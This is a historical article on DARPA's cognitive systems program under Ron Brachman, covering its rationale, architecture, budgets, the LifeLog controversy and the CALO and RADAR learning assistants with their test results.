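# Ron Brachman's cognitive systems program at DARPA, 2002 to 2005

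## The 2002 proposal for computers that know what they are doing

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the US military. Its computing office, the Information Processing Technology Office (IPTO), pays universities and companies to work on problems in computer science. The computer scientist Ron Brachman directed IPTO from 2002 to 2005 and turned it toward what he called cognitive systems, which were computers that would reason, learn from experience, explain their actions and cope with events their designers had not foreseen. The slogan of the time was that they would know what they were doing. IPTO's largest cognitive systems program began in 2003 and aimed to develop office assistants that learn.

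### DARPA and its computing office before 2002

The United States created DARPA after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957. The agency relies on program managers, who design research programs, choose the teams and judge their progress. In *DARPA State of the Union*, Tony Tether (2002), the agency's director from 2001, told contractors that it had roughly 140 program managers, who stay about four years each and are grouped into offices by interest. A manager with an idea first has to persuade the office's director, who can provide a little money for a trial. If the trial goes well, the manager proposes a full program and DARPA publishes a call for proposals. Tether acknowledged that the agency drops ideas that don't work, then tries them again years later, when the people who remember the failure have left and a newcomer takes up the idea. He estimated that the technology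 behind the Predator and Global Hawk drones took about four tries.

DARPA's IPTO opened in 1962 under J. C. R. Licklider, who wanted people and computers to work in close partnership. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed that people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and make the final judgments. Computers already helped solve problems that people had formulated. He wanted them to help formulate problems too, and to share in decisions without "inflexible dependence on predetermined programs". Brachman cited this vision repeatedly forty years later.

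DARPA's first AI projects tried to build whole intelligent systems. Brachman, Gunning and Burke, who describe these projects in *DARPA's Impact on AI* (2020), all worked on DARPA's AI programs, and DARPA supported the article. From 1966 to 1972 SRI, then the Stanford Research Institute, built Shakey, a wheeled robot that moved between a few rooms, pushed boxes and worked light switches. Told to push a box off a platform, Shakey could infer that it first had to roll up a ramp. In the 1980s DARPA tried again on a larger scale. The Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-wheeled robot, crossed open country using its own sensor data in August 1987. Over about a year of trials it reached 5 km/h and completed about 75 percent of its test runs. DARPA cancelled it in 1988. The Pilot's Associate, software meant to serve as a crew member in fighter aircraft, produced useful engineering lessons but no system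 that pilots could fly with.

Both projects belonged to Strategic Computing, a program on which DARPA spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. The best outside account is *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), by two historians whom DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding before they finished. They credit the program with real advances in speech recognition and parallel computers. The program did not achieve machine intelligence, its stated aim, and in their judgment it "failed for want of connection" between the parts. Researchers went back to treating vision, speech, planning and machine learning as separate specialties, each with its own methods and community. By then a successor office had absorbed IPTO, in 1986 according to Roland and Shiman.

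DARPA re-formed IPTO in 2002 with Brachman as director and Zachary Lemnios, a microelectronics specialist, as his deputy. Brachman came from AT&T, where he had led research in artificial intelligence and communications. His field was knowledge representation, the study of how to write down facts and concepts so that a program can draw conclusions from them, and DARPA's official biography credits his work with founding one of its subfields. In *DARPA tech chief envisions the future*, a Nextgov profile from his time at the agency, he suggested that IPTO might not need the world's best computer vision or speech understanding, and asked what would happen if the two worked together.

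### The argument from complexity

DARPA dated its call for proposals June 12, 2002. Brachman made the case for it that summer in a speech at DARPATech, the agency's conference in Anaheim, California, and again in November in an article with Lemnios.

The case begins with the success of the hardware industry. Processors had become fast and memory cheap, so programmers had written ever larger programs. Brachman said that PC applications of 50 megabytes were commonplace and that industrial ones ran past five million lines of code. Every addition gave intruders another way in, created another part that could fail, and meant more code to maintain and more for users to learn. Brachman and Lemnios (2002), in *DARPA's New Cognitive Systems Vision*, added that most of a system's lifetime cost now came after its production. Faster chips would only let people build bigger versions of the same thing,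 and Brachman told the conference that better software engineering would not be enough either.

He and Lemnios proposed making systems "more responsible for their own behavior and maintenance". A program that could tell what had gone wrong inside it, and repair or reconfigure itself, would need fewer experts to look after it. IPTO was still opening with this argument two years later. In the slide presentation *Cognitive Systems*, Graybill (2004) complained of runaway costs, short lifespans and users who had to adapt to machines that should have adapted to them.

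### What counts as a cognitive system

In the text of the call DARPA listed five abilities that a cognitive system has, "among other things".

The kind of system Brachman proposed can reason in a variety of ways, from strict deduction (Socrates is a man, all men are mortal, so Socrates is mortal) to educated guesses, using a large stock of suitably represented knowledge. It can learn from its experiences and perform better as they accumulate. It can explain itself and accept direction, so the owner of a stalled PC could ask what the machine was doing and tell it to stop. It can be aware of its own behavior and reflect on its own capabilities. For example, it can detect when it has reached a dead end, or when it should ask someone for a missing fact because more reasoning will not supply it. It can also respond robustly to surprises.

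Brachman presented robustness as something the other four items would produce, and DARPA's press release (2002) ranked it as the most important of the five. DARPA's *Cognitive Information Processing Technology* (2003), a public notice dated June 2002, identifies the "brittleness" of expert systems as the problem to avoid. These programs, fashionable in the 1980s, applied rules that engineers had collected from human specialists, and they tended to fail on cases the rules did not cover.

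The list is a loose test of whether somebody has built such a system. Rex Brooks, discussing the call with colleagues on a mailing list, had trouble with the second item and asked what would count as proof of learning (Brooks, 2003, *PIP-Bullet2-Cognitive Information Processing Technology*). He wrote that an agent that corrects its wrong beliefs by trial and error will improve statistically but may never learn how to learn, which seemed to him more important. He also asked how an agent should choose which past experiences to apply to a new situation. DARPA's notice left much of this to the applicants, who had to specify their own quantitative measures of progress. That was reasonable for a call meant to attract ideas, but it meant that two teams could satisfy the definition with very different systems.

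### The proposed architecture

Brachman sketched a possible architecture for a cognitive system. A cognitive architecture describes the parts of a mind or an intelligent program and how they exchange information.

Signals enter through perception, which uses what the system already knows to divide the stream of sensor readings into objects and events. A person in a lecture hall, for example, hears a voice and would find it very hard to hear only undifferentiated sound.

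Three types of process run behind perception, most likely in parallel. Reactive processes respond to an input quickly and without reasoning. They include reflexes and skills that have become automatic through long practice. Deliberative processes use stored knowledge to do what people ordinarily call thinking, such as planning a day's errands or finding the right words for a sentence. Reflective processes examine the system's own reasoning. When an attempt to solve a problem isn't working, they can stop it and start a different approach.

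These processes use two memories. Long-term memory holds concepts and definitions, records of particular episodes, and statements of fact. Short-term memory is mostly a buffer for current work. The system outputs results through effectors, such as wheels or a speech synthesizer. A process in one part of the system can interrupt a process in another, and both deliberation and reflection can change what perception looks for.

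Brachman deliberately left a box for learning out of the sketch because learning seemed to him to cover several different activities, and he did not know whether they shared a mechanism. These included acquiring a skill, learning a language, finding patterns in data and remembering where one has been. He expected learning to occur throughout the system.

Driving shows how the parts would work together. Brachman used it to distinguish reactive from deliberative processes. David Gunning, who managed the assistant program, later developed a fuller example in *Beyond Science Fiction* (2004), in which a visitor finds the way to DARPA's headquarters in Virginia for the first time. Suppose that the driver is a machine and the only bridge on its planned route has closed.

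Perception turns the camera image into lanes, cars and brake lights. Long-term memory contains the fact that it is rush hour, so perception checks for brake lights more often. When the car ahead slows, a reactive process brakes at once. Meanwhile, a deliberative process plans the route, with the map in long-term memory and the next turn in short-term memory. At the closed bridge it computes a detour, but the map does not show the closure, so that detour and the next one both lead back to the bridge. The deliberative process is correctly finding the shortest route on a wrong map, and it could keep doing so indefinitely. A reflective process, which has been tracking the planner's results, detects that three plans have failed at the same place. It suspends the planning, marks the map as doubtful there, and has the machine pull over and ask for directions, using the wheels and speaker as effectors.

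By the next trip, the system has corrected its map, added an entry to its memory of episodes, and improved its planner's estimate of the travel time. After enough trips, the route becomes nearly automatic. Gunning contrasted this with a car's GPS navigator, which would beat the human visitor on the first day but give exactly the same route every day after, and would be no use if the visitor took the train.

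The example also shows that the sketch does not specify when reflection should step in. If it interrupts after one failure, it will abandon good plans that had bad luck, and if it waits for twenty failures, the car will run out of fuel. Brachman said that the details needed a lot of work, and in 2020 he and his coauthors wrote that the diagram, which IPTO used internally, was a simplified framework for discussion and not necessarily a recipe.

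### Research areas and the order of applications

IPTO planned to work in six areas:

- computational perception
- representation and reasoning
- learning
- communication and interaction
- coordinated teams of cognitive systems
- robust software and hardware to run them on

Architecture applied to all the topics on the list. DARPA's notice gave it a separate entry and added another for scientific and mathematical foundations, bringing the total to eight.

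Brachman described applications ranging from simple to complex. The simplest was software with some measure of self-awareness that could help its programmer debug it. Next came a computer network that would learn to recognize new forms of attack and adapt its routing and defenses. The third was an independent agent that would take instructions in ordinary language and pick out the interesting items from a flood of information. The most complex were large systems of people and machines that would work intelligently as a whole. He thought success might bring Licklider's symbiosis within one or two dozen years, somewhere between 2014 and 2026.

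In November, Brachman and Lemnios repeated the ladder as a possible long-term agenda, but announced that IPTO would start above the lowest rung and focus first on assistants: an executive assistant that adapts to its user over the years, or an associate that anticipates the needs of a battlefield commander. An amendment to the call from the same month, reproduced in SAM Daily (2002), made a personal assistant the "focal challenge" and required that the technology be reusable elsewhere. By 2004, the idea was presented to the public mainly through the assistant. Nextgov's *DARPA aims for machine cognition* (2004) quotes Brachman calling existing computers "creatures of ignorance" and describes the goal as a machine that learns what its user will want next.

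An assistant is a sensible test for an integrated system because it needs language, memory, planning and learning at once. But it addresses the complaint about complexity less directly than software that helps to debug itself, which would make the code itself easier to maintain. An assistant that sorts a commander's messages spares the user some of the trouble of dealing with the millions of lines of code underneath, but leaves that code unchanged.

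### Why now?

Brachman expected his audience to object that artificial intelligence had promised all this before and failed to deliver. He gave three reasons to think 2002 was different. AI had made real progress over twenty years, and learning algorithms were now used on huge industrial data sets and speech recognition in the national telephone network. Hardware was approaching the point where chips as complex as a primate's brain were foreseeable, though he would not say when. And brain imaging had begun what looked like a golden age in neuroscience. He also said there was no choice, because continuing with the same approach would fail.

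The last point, that the need is urgent, is not evidence that anyone can build such computers. The other three have an awkward precedent in Strategic Computing. According to Roland and Shiman, that program started from the belief of Robert Kahn, IPTO's director in the early 1980s, that chips, computer architecture and AI were all ready for large advances and might together produce intelligent machines. Brachman and Lemnios made the same kind of argument. They conceded that no single factor was decisive and rested their case on the "convergence" of computing power, brain science and practical experience.

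Hardware is probably the weakest of the three taken alone. Strategic Computing got its powerful parallel machines, but AI researchers could not make much use of them because most of their symbolic programs ran step by step and did not divide well among many processors. Neither the speech nor the article connects any particular finding from neuroscience to any part of the proposed design. The three types of process come with everyday examples, such as driving and planning a vacation.

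AI had progressed since Strategic Computing, whose great disappointments had been vision and expert systems. By 2004 Gunning could point to programs that detected credit card fraud better than people did, diagnosed faults aboard spacecraft, or had taught themselves backgammon well enough to beat the world champion. But each of these programs did one job, and the earlier effort had failed at combining components into a larger system. Gunning acknowledged that a gap remained between the individual "science projects" and a complete working system. The record up to 2002 therefore justified another attempt, of the kind Tether thought DARPA existed to make, but gave little reason to expect it to succeed.

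### Would cognition make software simpler?

The argument from complexity has a more basic difficulty. Brachman argued that more elements mean more ways to go wrong. A system that reasons, learns and monitors itself contains everything an ordinary system does, plus the machinery for those abilities, so it ought to have more ways to go wrong too.

Lockheed's team on the Pilot's Associate built five expert systems and used detailed engineering methods to make sure they communicated properly, which they did. Yet when the team ran them together, each followed its own strategy and the pilot received conflicting advice. No single component was faulty, and checking the interfaces had not revealed the problem. To fix it, the team added a shared graph of plans and goals that tied the machine's planning to what the pilot was trying to do. The episode is some evidence that combining reasoning programs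 can create new kinds of failure, but also that explicit knowledge about goals, which Brachman wanted systems to have, can help fix them.

Learning also makes a system harder to test. Engineers test a program before they release it, and the results are informative because the program will behave the same way afterward. A system that learns changes its behavior after release, so the earlier tests only partly apply. Someone has to check whether the changes are improvements, though they usually will be.

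The best reply on Brachman's behalf is that a machine can be more complex inside and still be simpler to use. An automatic gearbox has a more intricate mechanism than a manual one but is easier to drive. Much of what he and Lemnios promised fits this pattern, such as systems that non-experts could configure and operate. The argument is sound for ease of use but much weaker for security and maintenance, which depend on the internal mechanism. An automatic gearbox is also harder to repair. Brachman recognized part of this problem, since he made robust software and hardware one of his six areas and said that cognitive systems would themselves need fault tolerance and security. But he did not explain why self-maintenance would save more work than the additional machinery would create.

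### Two senses of knowing

The slogan can mean something fairly modest. In the call, reflective processes "operate based on observations made about the system itself". A program would qualify if it recorded its own steps, compared the actual results with the predicted results, changed method after repeated failure and could report the reasons for its actions. The car at the closed bridge does no more than this. Such a program is hard to build well, but building it doesn't require first settling what consciousness is.

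In the speech Brachman went further, saying that reflection is even more powerful with self-awareness, which he described as the realization that we are individuals with certain capabilities, that we exist here and now with a past different from other people's, and that we are conscious, reasoning beings. The press release referred to "facilities for self-awareness" and to systems that "possess imagination", which it defined as the ability to invent scenarios and plan for them. The headline of Computerworld's *Good Morning, Dave* (2002) recalls HAL, the talking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the article quoted the inventor Ray Kurzweil on the usefulness of intelligence in autonomous weapons.

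Brachman's case for robustness relies on some of what he included under self-awareness. A system needs a record of its abilities and history to judge whether it can handle a task. The case doesn't depend on consciousness, because a program must detect that it is in a blind alley to leave it, but it doesn't need subjective experience to do so. Even self-awareness in this modest sense remained a research problem. Two years after the speech, with the assistant program under way, Gunning still listed among the open questions how a system can tell that it is in a new situation and how it can know what it doesn't know.

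## Programs, budgets and disputes, 2003 to 2005

Between 2003 and 2005 IPTO turned Brachman's proposal into about a dozen research programs. By fiscal 2005 the programs had their own line of about $150 million in the defense budget. The most controversial program, LifeLog, would have recorded nearly everything a person did, and DARPA dropped it in early 2004.

### The open call

The 2002 call for proposals, BAA 02-21, was a broad agency announcement, which invites ideas on a subject rather than ordering a particular product. Researchers could apply at any time during the following year, and DARPA later extended the deadline to June 2004. IPTO reviewed proposals as they arrived and made funding decisions after each review, so late applicants competed for whatever remained of the year's money. DARPA ranked scientific merit first among its six criteria, plans for getting results to military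 forces fifth, and realistic costs last. It excluded work that would mainly make small improvements to existing practice and strongly preferred integrated systems to narrow projects.

IPTO could also add more specific requests to the call, and it published the first, for a personal assistant, on November 20, 2002. DARPA wanted full proposals by December 19 and waived the usual preliminary abstracts because time was short. Each proposal had to come from a team of organizations, with one of them responsible for combining the work. DARPA expected to award only contracts, which would give it "the desired level of control". After twelve months it would review each team's design and demonstration and decide whether to continue.

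That schedule did not suit the goal well, since the assistant was supposed to learn from its user over months or years. DARPA's suggested milestones partly allowed for this. A team could show basic meeting scheduling at twelve months and leave conversation in ordinary language until the third year.

The request almost certainly led to PAL, the assistant program. In *Helping Machines Think Different*, the journalist Noah Shachtman reported in July 2003 that IPTO had recently awarded $29 million for it. PAL then stood for "Perceptive Assistant that Learns", and "Personalized" later replaced "Perceptive".

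### The main programs

IPTO divided the abilities in Brachman's definition among separate programs. The dates below refer to the first known call, award or budget entry.

| Program | Ability sought | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL) | Learning a user's habits and preferences | 2003 |
| Real-World Reasoning | Combining several kinds of reasoning | Call in 2003 |
| LifeLog | Memory for episodes in a person's life | Call in 2003 |
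| Self-Regenerative Systems | Self-repair after faults and attacks | By fiscal 2004 |
| Architectures for Cognitive Information Processing (ACIP) | Hardware suited to reasoning and learning | By fiscal 2004 |
| Advanced Soldier Sensor Information System and Technology (ASSIST) | Perception and memory of events on patrol | Call in 2004 |
| COORDINATORs | Teamwork between military units | By February 2005 |
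| Real-World Learning | Transfer of skills to unfamiliar situations | By February 2005 |
| Learning Applied to Ground Robots | Learning to navigate difficult terrain | By February 2005 |
| Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA) | A design modeled on the human mind and brain | 2005 |
| Integrated Learning | Learning a procedure from an example | 2006, after Brachman's term |

The Department of Defense's *Cognitive Computing Systems* (2005), which justified the budget to Congress, describes these programs most fully. COORDINATORs, for example, would give each unit in the field a software partner that tracked people and resources. When events upset the plan, the partners would negotiate changes to timing and assignments. Each would also have a reflective process, in the modest sense of the 2002 call, that reasoned about how to allocate its own processing time so that it could work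 on hard problems and still answer quickly.

Self-knowledge, the ability named in the slogan, had no large program of its own, though it was one of PAL's many goals. A small group of projects, formerly called Self-Aware Collective Systems and renamed Self-Sufficient Collective Systems, had $2.3 million in 2005. These projects were actually about sharing battlefield information.

Some of the work continued earlier projects under a new heading. A program for self-configuring radio networks grew out of DARPA's Adaptive Networking program, and Self-Regenerative Systems built on earlier research into software that keeps running after a failure. The second-largest budget item in 2004, at $21.2 million, funded work to help soldiers and commanders absorb information, partly by measuring their attention and memory under stress. Giving a computer this information about its user is useful but has little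 to do with building one that can reason about itself.

Integrated Learning dates from after Brachman's time at DARPA. Beizer reported in *DARPA awards artificial intelligence work* that BBN Technologies had received a $5.5 million contract that could grow to $24 million over four years. BBN's software would learn from an example how to plan medical evacuations from Fallujah, Iraq.

### The budget

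The budget line had three projects. The amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Project | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 (request) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Systems Computing Foundations | 20.4 | 27.6 | 33.7 |
| Learning, Reasoning, and Integrated Cognitive Systems | 47.8 | 81.8 | 113.9 |
| Collective Cognitive Systems and Interfaces | 40.0 | 40.4 | 53.2 |
| Total | 108.2 | 149.8 | 200.8 |

In the original document, the totals for 2004 are all zero because the department created this budget line in fiscal 2005, to follow the intent of Congress, and the 2004 money came from an older line. The department still noted what each group of programs received in 2004, and the first column is the sum of those amounts. The 2005 figure is the budget after Congress cut it by $1.4 million. The 2006 figure is the department's February 2005 request.

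The Department of Defense's *Cognitive Computing Systems* (2007) lists a total of $159.2 million for 2006, about a fifth less than the request. For 2007 the department asked for $220.1 million, and Congress cut $41.2 million from that. Funding for cognitive computing therefore kept growing after Brachman left, but much more slowly than IPTO had planned. In 2005 the department expected the annual budget to reach $309 million by 2011. Two years later it had lowered that forecast to $219 million, partly because it was moving mature work to other budget lines.

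The spending also shows how far IPTO had moved from Brachman's 2002 argument about complexity. In 2005 the programs closest to that argument, on self-repair, security and self-managing networks, together received $26 million, about a sixth of the total. The group that contained PAL received $45.4 million. IPTO's decision to start with assistants had been about the order of work, but it also determined which work IPTO protected when the 2006 money fell short. Self-Regenerative Systems ended up with $6.5 million of the $12 million requested, while PAL's group kept $49.5 million of $57.2 million.

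### LifeLog

An assistant that improves with experience needs a record of it. Brachman told Shachtman that people remember their lives in episodes, such as a vacation in Bermuda or a taxi ride to the airport, and that he wanted computers to remember the same way. If an assistant could look back and find that people kept missing meetings at rush hour, it could learn to schedule meetings at other times.

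IPTO meant LifeLog to supply this kind of memory. It published the call for proposals, DARPA's *LifeLog* (2003), on May 7, with Douglas Gage as program manager. Worn cameras, microphones and other sensors would capture what the user saw, heard and felt, along with their location and physical state. Software would collect email, calendar entries, phone calls, web transactions and scanned letters. The system would also keep copies of the television, newspapers, books and websites the user came across, or at least pointers to them.

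The difficult part was turning all this into a memory. LifeLog would cut each stream of data into pieces, such as a stretch of movement or one person's speech, and label them. It would group the pieces into events, and the events into episodes, until it could infer that the user had taken the 8:30 flight from Washington to Boston. A calendar entry, an email from the airline and a phone call for a taxi would make this easier. From a long enough timeline, the system would infer the user's habits and relationships, and eventually plans and goals. In tests, users would wear the equipment on a trip to Washington, and the developers would measure how correct and complete the system's account of the trip was.

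DARPA was already under attack over Terrorism Information Awareness (TIA), a data-mining project aimed at finding terrorists. In a review of TIA, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2003) wrote that it would not be surprised if LifeLog joined the same family of surveillance programs within a year or two. *Super Diary Worries Privacy Activists*, a news story from that year, raised the possibility that private companies would acquire powerful software for analyzing behavior. Brachman repeatedly told Shachtman that IPTO had "absolutely no interest or intention" of using its technology for profiling. He also said military leaders would decide how to use the technology.

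The objection only partly applies to LifeLog as designed. The system would record the person wearing it, so it would be a poor way to spy on anyone who refused to put it on, and the first wearers would be the developers. But it would also record everyone the wearer talked to, and DARPA asked applicants how several people's LifeLogs might share both sides of a conversation.

The stronger objection concerns the software for drawing inferences. A program that can work out someone's habits and relationships from emails, purchases and phone calls can do the same with records that a government or company has collected without that person's permission. Brachman's assurance was about his own office's intentions and could not cover what later users might do. DARPA required applicants to address privacy during development, but it listed how the system itself should enforce privacy as a topic for optional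 later work, a strange choice for a program of this kind.

DARPA dropped LifeLog in late January 2004, according to *LifeLog Dead* (2004). DARPA's spokeswoman gave "a change in priorities" as the only reason. *Trench Art* puts the decision in February and attributes it to Tether. Lee Tien of the EFF thought the reaction to TIA had made the agency "gun-shy". Congress had eliminated TIA, and in July 2003 DARPA had withdrawn a market for betting on terrorist attacks almost as soon as its details became public. Tien's explanation is plausible, though DARPA never confirmed it. The assistant program continued without LifeLog.

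IPTO also kept pursuing the underlying idea. The Grand Text Auto blog post *DARPA/IPTO Program in Narrative Intelligence?* (2003) describes a proposed program on episodic memory that Gage presented at an IPTO conference two months before the cancellation. In 2004 the office published a call for DARPA's *Advanced Soldier Sensor Information System and Technology (ASSIST)*, in which soldiers would wear the sensors. The first version would store video, photographs and spoken notes with their locations. A later version would automatically pick out important objects and events and add them to maps.

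Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, quoted in *Pentagon's LifeLog Revived?* (2004), found the new setting "slightly more plausible" and the military purpose clearer. The Department of Defense could point to a specific problem from the war in Iraq, where soldiers under stress found it hard to report accurately what they had seen. ASSIST needed much of the same technology as LifeLog. It would record patrols rather than private lives, though the recordings would still include the civilians whom the soldiers met.

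### Tether and the Grand Challenges

At the same time, Tether supported a second approach to integrated AI, the DARPA Grand Challenge. Teams built driverless cars to cross a desert, and DARPA paid the winner a prize. Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford University's team, credits Tether and the program manager Ron Kurjanowicz in a short essay printed with *DARPA's Impact on AI*.

The first race, in 2004, offered a $1 million prize and drew 106 applications. The course ran 142 miles through the Mojave Desert, and none of the 15 finalists got farther than nine miles. Eighteen months later, Stanford won $2 million when its car, Stanley, finished first on a 132-mile course in Nevada.

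Sources disagree on how many cars finished the 2005 contest. Thrun counts five, while Brachman, Gunning and Burke give four in one passage of their article and six in another. Five is the most likely number. Brachman and his coauthors also report six finishers for the next contest, held in city traffic in 2007, so they may have confused the two. The count of four may leave out a car that finished too slowly to qualify.

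With a prize, unlike a research contract, DARPA did not have to choose a design in advance, and anyone could see whether a car had reached the end. Stanley's software combined sensing, planning and control, and it used machine learning both before and during the race. It had no long-term symbolic planner like those in many AI architectures. The car also didn't need to explain its actions, take advice or apply its skills to a different task, so the race tested only part of what Brachman meant by a cognitive system. But it was a much clearer test than anything in the 2002 call of whether separate components could work together in an unpredictable place.

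### The argument for integration

Brachman was also president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, from 2003 to 2005. In his presidential address, published in the society's magazine as *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts* (2006), he argued that AI had split into specialties with little interest in one another. He thought this was bad for a society that was supposed to represent the whole field, and worse for the science. In his view, intelligence comes from the interaction of many components that are not intelligent by themselves, and nobody studies that interaction if every researcher studies a single component. He wanted the field to return to its original aim through work on architecture, integrated systems and grand challenges, and he was somewhat encouraged by recent large projects of the type his DARPA office had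 been funding.

Others in the field had reached similar conclusions. In *AAAI*, Bobrow (2005) called the interaction of components in larger systems the most important challenge facing AI. In *The Coevolution of AI and AAAI*, Mackworth (2005) thought architecture and integration had become central because researchers now had a full set of tools and could stop arguing about which was right.

In *How to Put the Pieces of AI Together Again*, Sloman (2006) argued that the split arose because AI researchers made extravagant predictions and, when these failed, repeatedly decided they had been using the wrong tools or forms of representation. Each new fashion then created another faction. If Sloman was right, large integrated projects could make the problem worse by promising too much again.

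Brachman restated his case with Gunning and Burke in *DARPA's Impact on AI*, fifteen years after leaving the agency. Their example is a person assembling a desk. Noticing that a drawer is upside down takes both eyesight and knowledge of what drawers are for. The person also has to connect written instructions with earlier experience, check that each action worked, and perhaps ask for help. They distinguish combining these abilities from ordinary systems integration, which ensures that programs can exchange data. An intelligent system has to reconcile what its parts believe and intend. If it contains several learning methods, for instance, they must not fill its long-term memory with contradictions.

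They also argue that researchers rarely attempt such work unless a sponsor pays for it. As former DARPA managers, they have an interest in that conclusion, but it has some support, since the specialties drifted apart in the years after Strategic Computing.

Another of their examples fits the argument less well. The Command Post of the Future, a DARPA program of the late 1990s that Gunning managed, began with modules for reasoning, planning, speech, gesture and information display. Developers and military users then tested and revised it together. By the time the Army adopted it as its command system, the developers had dropped the heavier knowledge-based components and the speech and gesture interface, leaving a set of shared displays that drew on dozens of sources of information. Integration clearly helped, but people did most of the reasoning.

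### Brachman's departure

Brachman left IPTO in 2005, when PAL was about two years old and BICA was just beginning. He later became chief scientist at Yahoo and head of its research labs. DARPA kept cognitive systems as a research area after he left. In 2009, DARPA's *Thrust Areas*, on IPTO's website, still listed them first among six areas of work, partly on the grounds that complex and fragile computer systems needed more and more people to look after them.

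## The learning assistants CALO and RADAR

PAL funded two large teams to build office assistants that would improve with use. SRI International led CALO (Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes). Carnegie Mellon University led RADAR (Reflective Agents with Distributed Adaptive Reasoning) until SRI took that over too. In controlled tests, RADAR's learning clearly helped people with a difficult office job. There is less evidence that CALO's learning helped its users, but CALO is better known because Apple's Siri came out of it.

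### Aim and organization

DARPA's web page for the program, *Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL)*, repeated the 2002 definition of a cognitive system and added a military reason for building one. Command centers needed hundreds of staff to support a few decision-makers. If software assistants could do much of that work, the centers could be smaller, more mobile and less vulnerable. DARPA also applied Brachman's argument from complexity to the assistant, hoping to spend far less on information systems.

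Each team had three tiers. Researchers in the basic tier worked on separate problems such as machine learning, planning and language understanding. The integration tier selected the best results, modified them and combined them into one assistant. Brachman thought the field neglected integration, but under PAL it was some people's full-time job. The application tier worked with DARPA on versions for military commanders.

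Sources differ on how many people took part. Adam Cheyer, CALO's chief architect, counts more than 400 researchers from over 25 universities in an essay printed with *DARPA's Impact on AI*. A DARPA slide in the same article lists more than 100 university researchers and students. SRI's *Artificial intelligence* gives more than 300 researchers, 22 institutions and a cost of $150 million over five years, apparently for PAL as a whole. The slide may leave out staff at companies and institutes, and people joined and left over the years.

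### How CALO worked

CALO divided office work among four managers. The information manager searched and grouped the user's files and handled email, where it predicted how urgent a message was, whom to copy and what to attach. The task manager kept the to-do list, scheduled meetings and carried out routine procedures, which a user could teach it by demonstration or instruction. The meeting manager recognized speech and handwriting and tried to identify the topic of discussion and whether people had agreed. The knowledge manager stored CALO's information about people, projects and documents and searched for relationships among them.

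Suppose a user wants to meet two colleagues next Tuesday afternoon. The task manager translates the request into preferences about the time, place and participants, and relaxes some of them if the calendars are too full. The knowledge manager connects the colleagues' names to their messages and to the project they share. The information manager can then collect the documents, emails and open tasks the user will need, and suggest slides for a presentation or draft all of it. The meeting manager transcribes the meeting and notes any commitments. If a colleague promises a budget by Friday, the promise goes into the project plan.

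CALO could learn at almost every step. DARPA's diagram of the system lists seven kinds of learning: topics, preferences, tasks, activities, rules, facts and relations, and ontologies (the categories a system uses to sort what it knows). For example, a user who keeps moving early meetings to the afternoon reveals a preference, and one who demonstrates how to book a room teaches a task.

With so many learners in one system, some would reach incompatible conclusions. One that studies email might assign a budget file to Tuesday's meeting while another, which studies the calendar, assigns it to Thursday's. CALO's designers included a "probabilistic consistency engine" for such conflicts, and much of PAL's basic research was about combining logic with probability. Markov logic, one of the methods the researchers worked on, illustrates the principle. In ordinary logic, a state of the world that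 breaks a rule is impossible. In Markov logic each rule has a weight, and breaking it only makes the state less probable:

P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σᵢ wᵢnᵢ(x))

Here x is a possible state of the world, nᵢ(x) is the number of times rule i holds in that state, wᵢ is the rule's weight, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the conclusion from email has a weight of 1.5, the conclusion from the calendar has a weight of 0.5, and the file can belong to only one meeting. The odds for Tuesday are e^(1.5 − 0.5), or about 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of 73 percent. The assistant can put the file with Tuesday's papers and still keep the evidence for Thursday, in case another message changes the odds.

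### Learning in the wild

PAL's researchers wanted the assistants to "learn in the wild", meaning through ordinary use and without a programmer entering the knowledge. *The RADAR Test Methodology* (Steinfeld, Bennett and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a room's capacity. It counts as learning in the wild if RADAR determines that it needs the capacity of one room and asks the user, who looks up the number and types it in, but not if someone copies the specifications of all the campus buildings into RADAR at once.

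The number in the database is the same in both cases, but in the second the software identified a gap in its knowledge and found out how to fill it, which is close to one of Brachman's examples of reflection. The rule also stopped the teams from improving their results by typing in more facts, because RADAR had access to any knowledge entered by a programmer both with and without learning.

RADAR also learned from corrections. In *RADAR*, Freed, Carbonell and colleagues describe an email that asks for a new phone number on John Doe's web page. RADAR classifies the message as a request to change a person's details, finds the right form, selects John Doe's record and fills in the number. The user checks the form and submits it. If RADAR has chosen the wrong form or record, the user's correction becomes a training example.

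RADAR could prepare work freely but needed the user's approval for almost anything that other people would see. Faulring, Mohnkern and colleagues (2009), in *The Design and Evaluation of User Interfaces*, explain that a mistake could otherwise embarrass the user or leak private information. The designers also made the email classifier cautious, because beginners would have had trouble recognizing a wrong label. In the last major test, it applied 47 of the 102 task labels it should have and applied six incorrectly.

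### The RADAR tests

The RADAR team tested the system on a job too long to finish in the time allowed. Paid volunteers filled in for the ill or otherwise unavailable organizer of a four-day academic conference with more than 130 talks and posters. In the test of version 1.1, the organizer's inbox contained 107 messages, 42 of them irrelevant, and the volunteers learned that they had lost most of the conference rooms for a day and a half. They had two hours to rebuild the schedule, change catering and equipment orders, correct the website and write a briefing for the conference chair.

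One group of volunteers used ordinary office software: Outlook, an Excel spreadsheet and web forms. A second group used RADAR without anything it had learned through use, and a third used RADAR with that learning. Outside evaluators designed the crisis and a score from 0 to 1. The schedule, including its costs, counted for two-thirds of the score, and the website and briefing for one-sixth each.

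The table gives the mean scores, with the number of volunteers in parentheses.

| Test | Ordinary tools | Ordinary tools and a human assistant | RADAR without learning | RADAR with learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.1, 2005–06 (Steinfeld and colleagues) | 0.507 (29) | not tested | 0.534 (34) | 0.633 (32) |
| Year 2 (Freed and colleagues) | 0.402 (18) | not tested | 0.509 (18) | 0.630 (18) |
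| Year 3 (Freed and colleagues) | 0.409 (31) | 0.525 (20) | 0.534 (42) | 0.705 (32) |
| August 2008 (Faulring and colleagues) | not reported | not reported | 0.550 (23) | 0.754 (28) |

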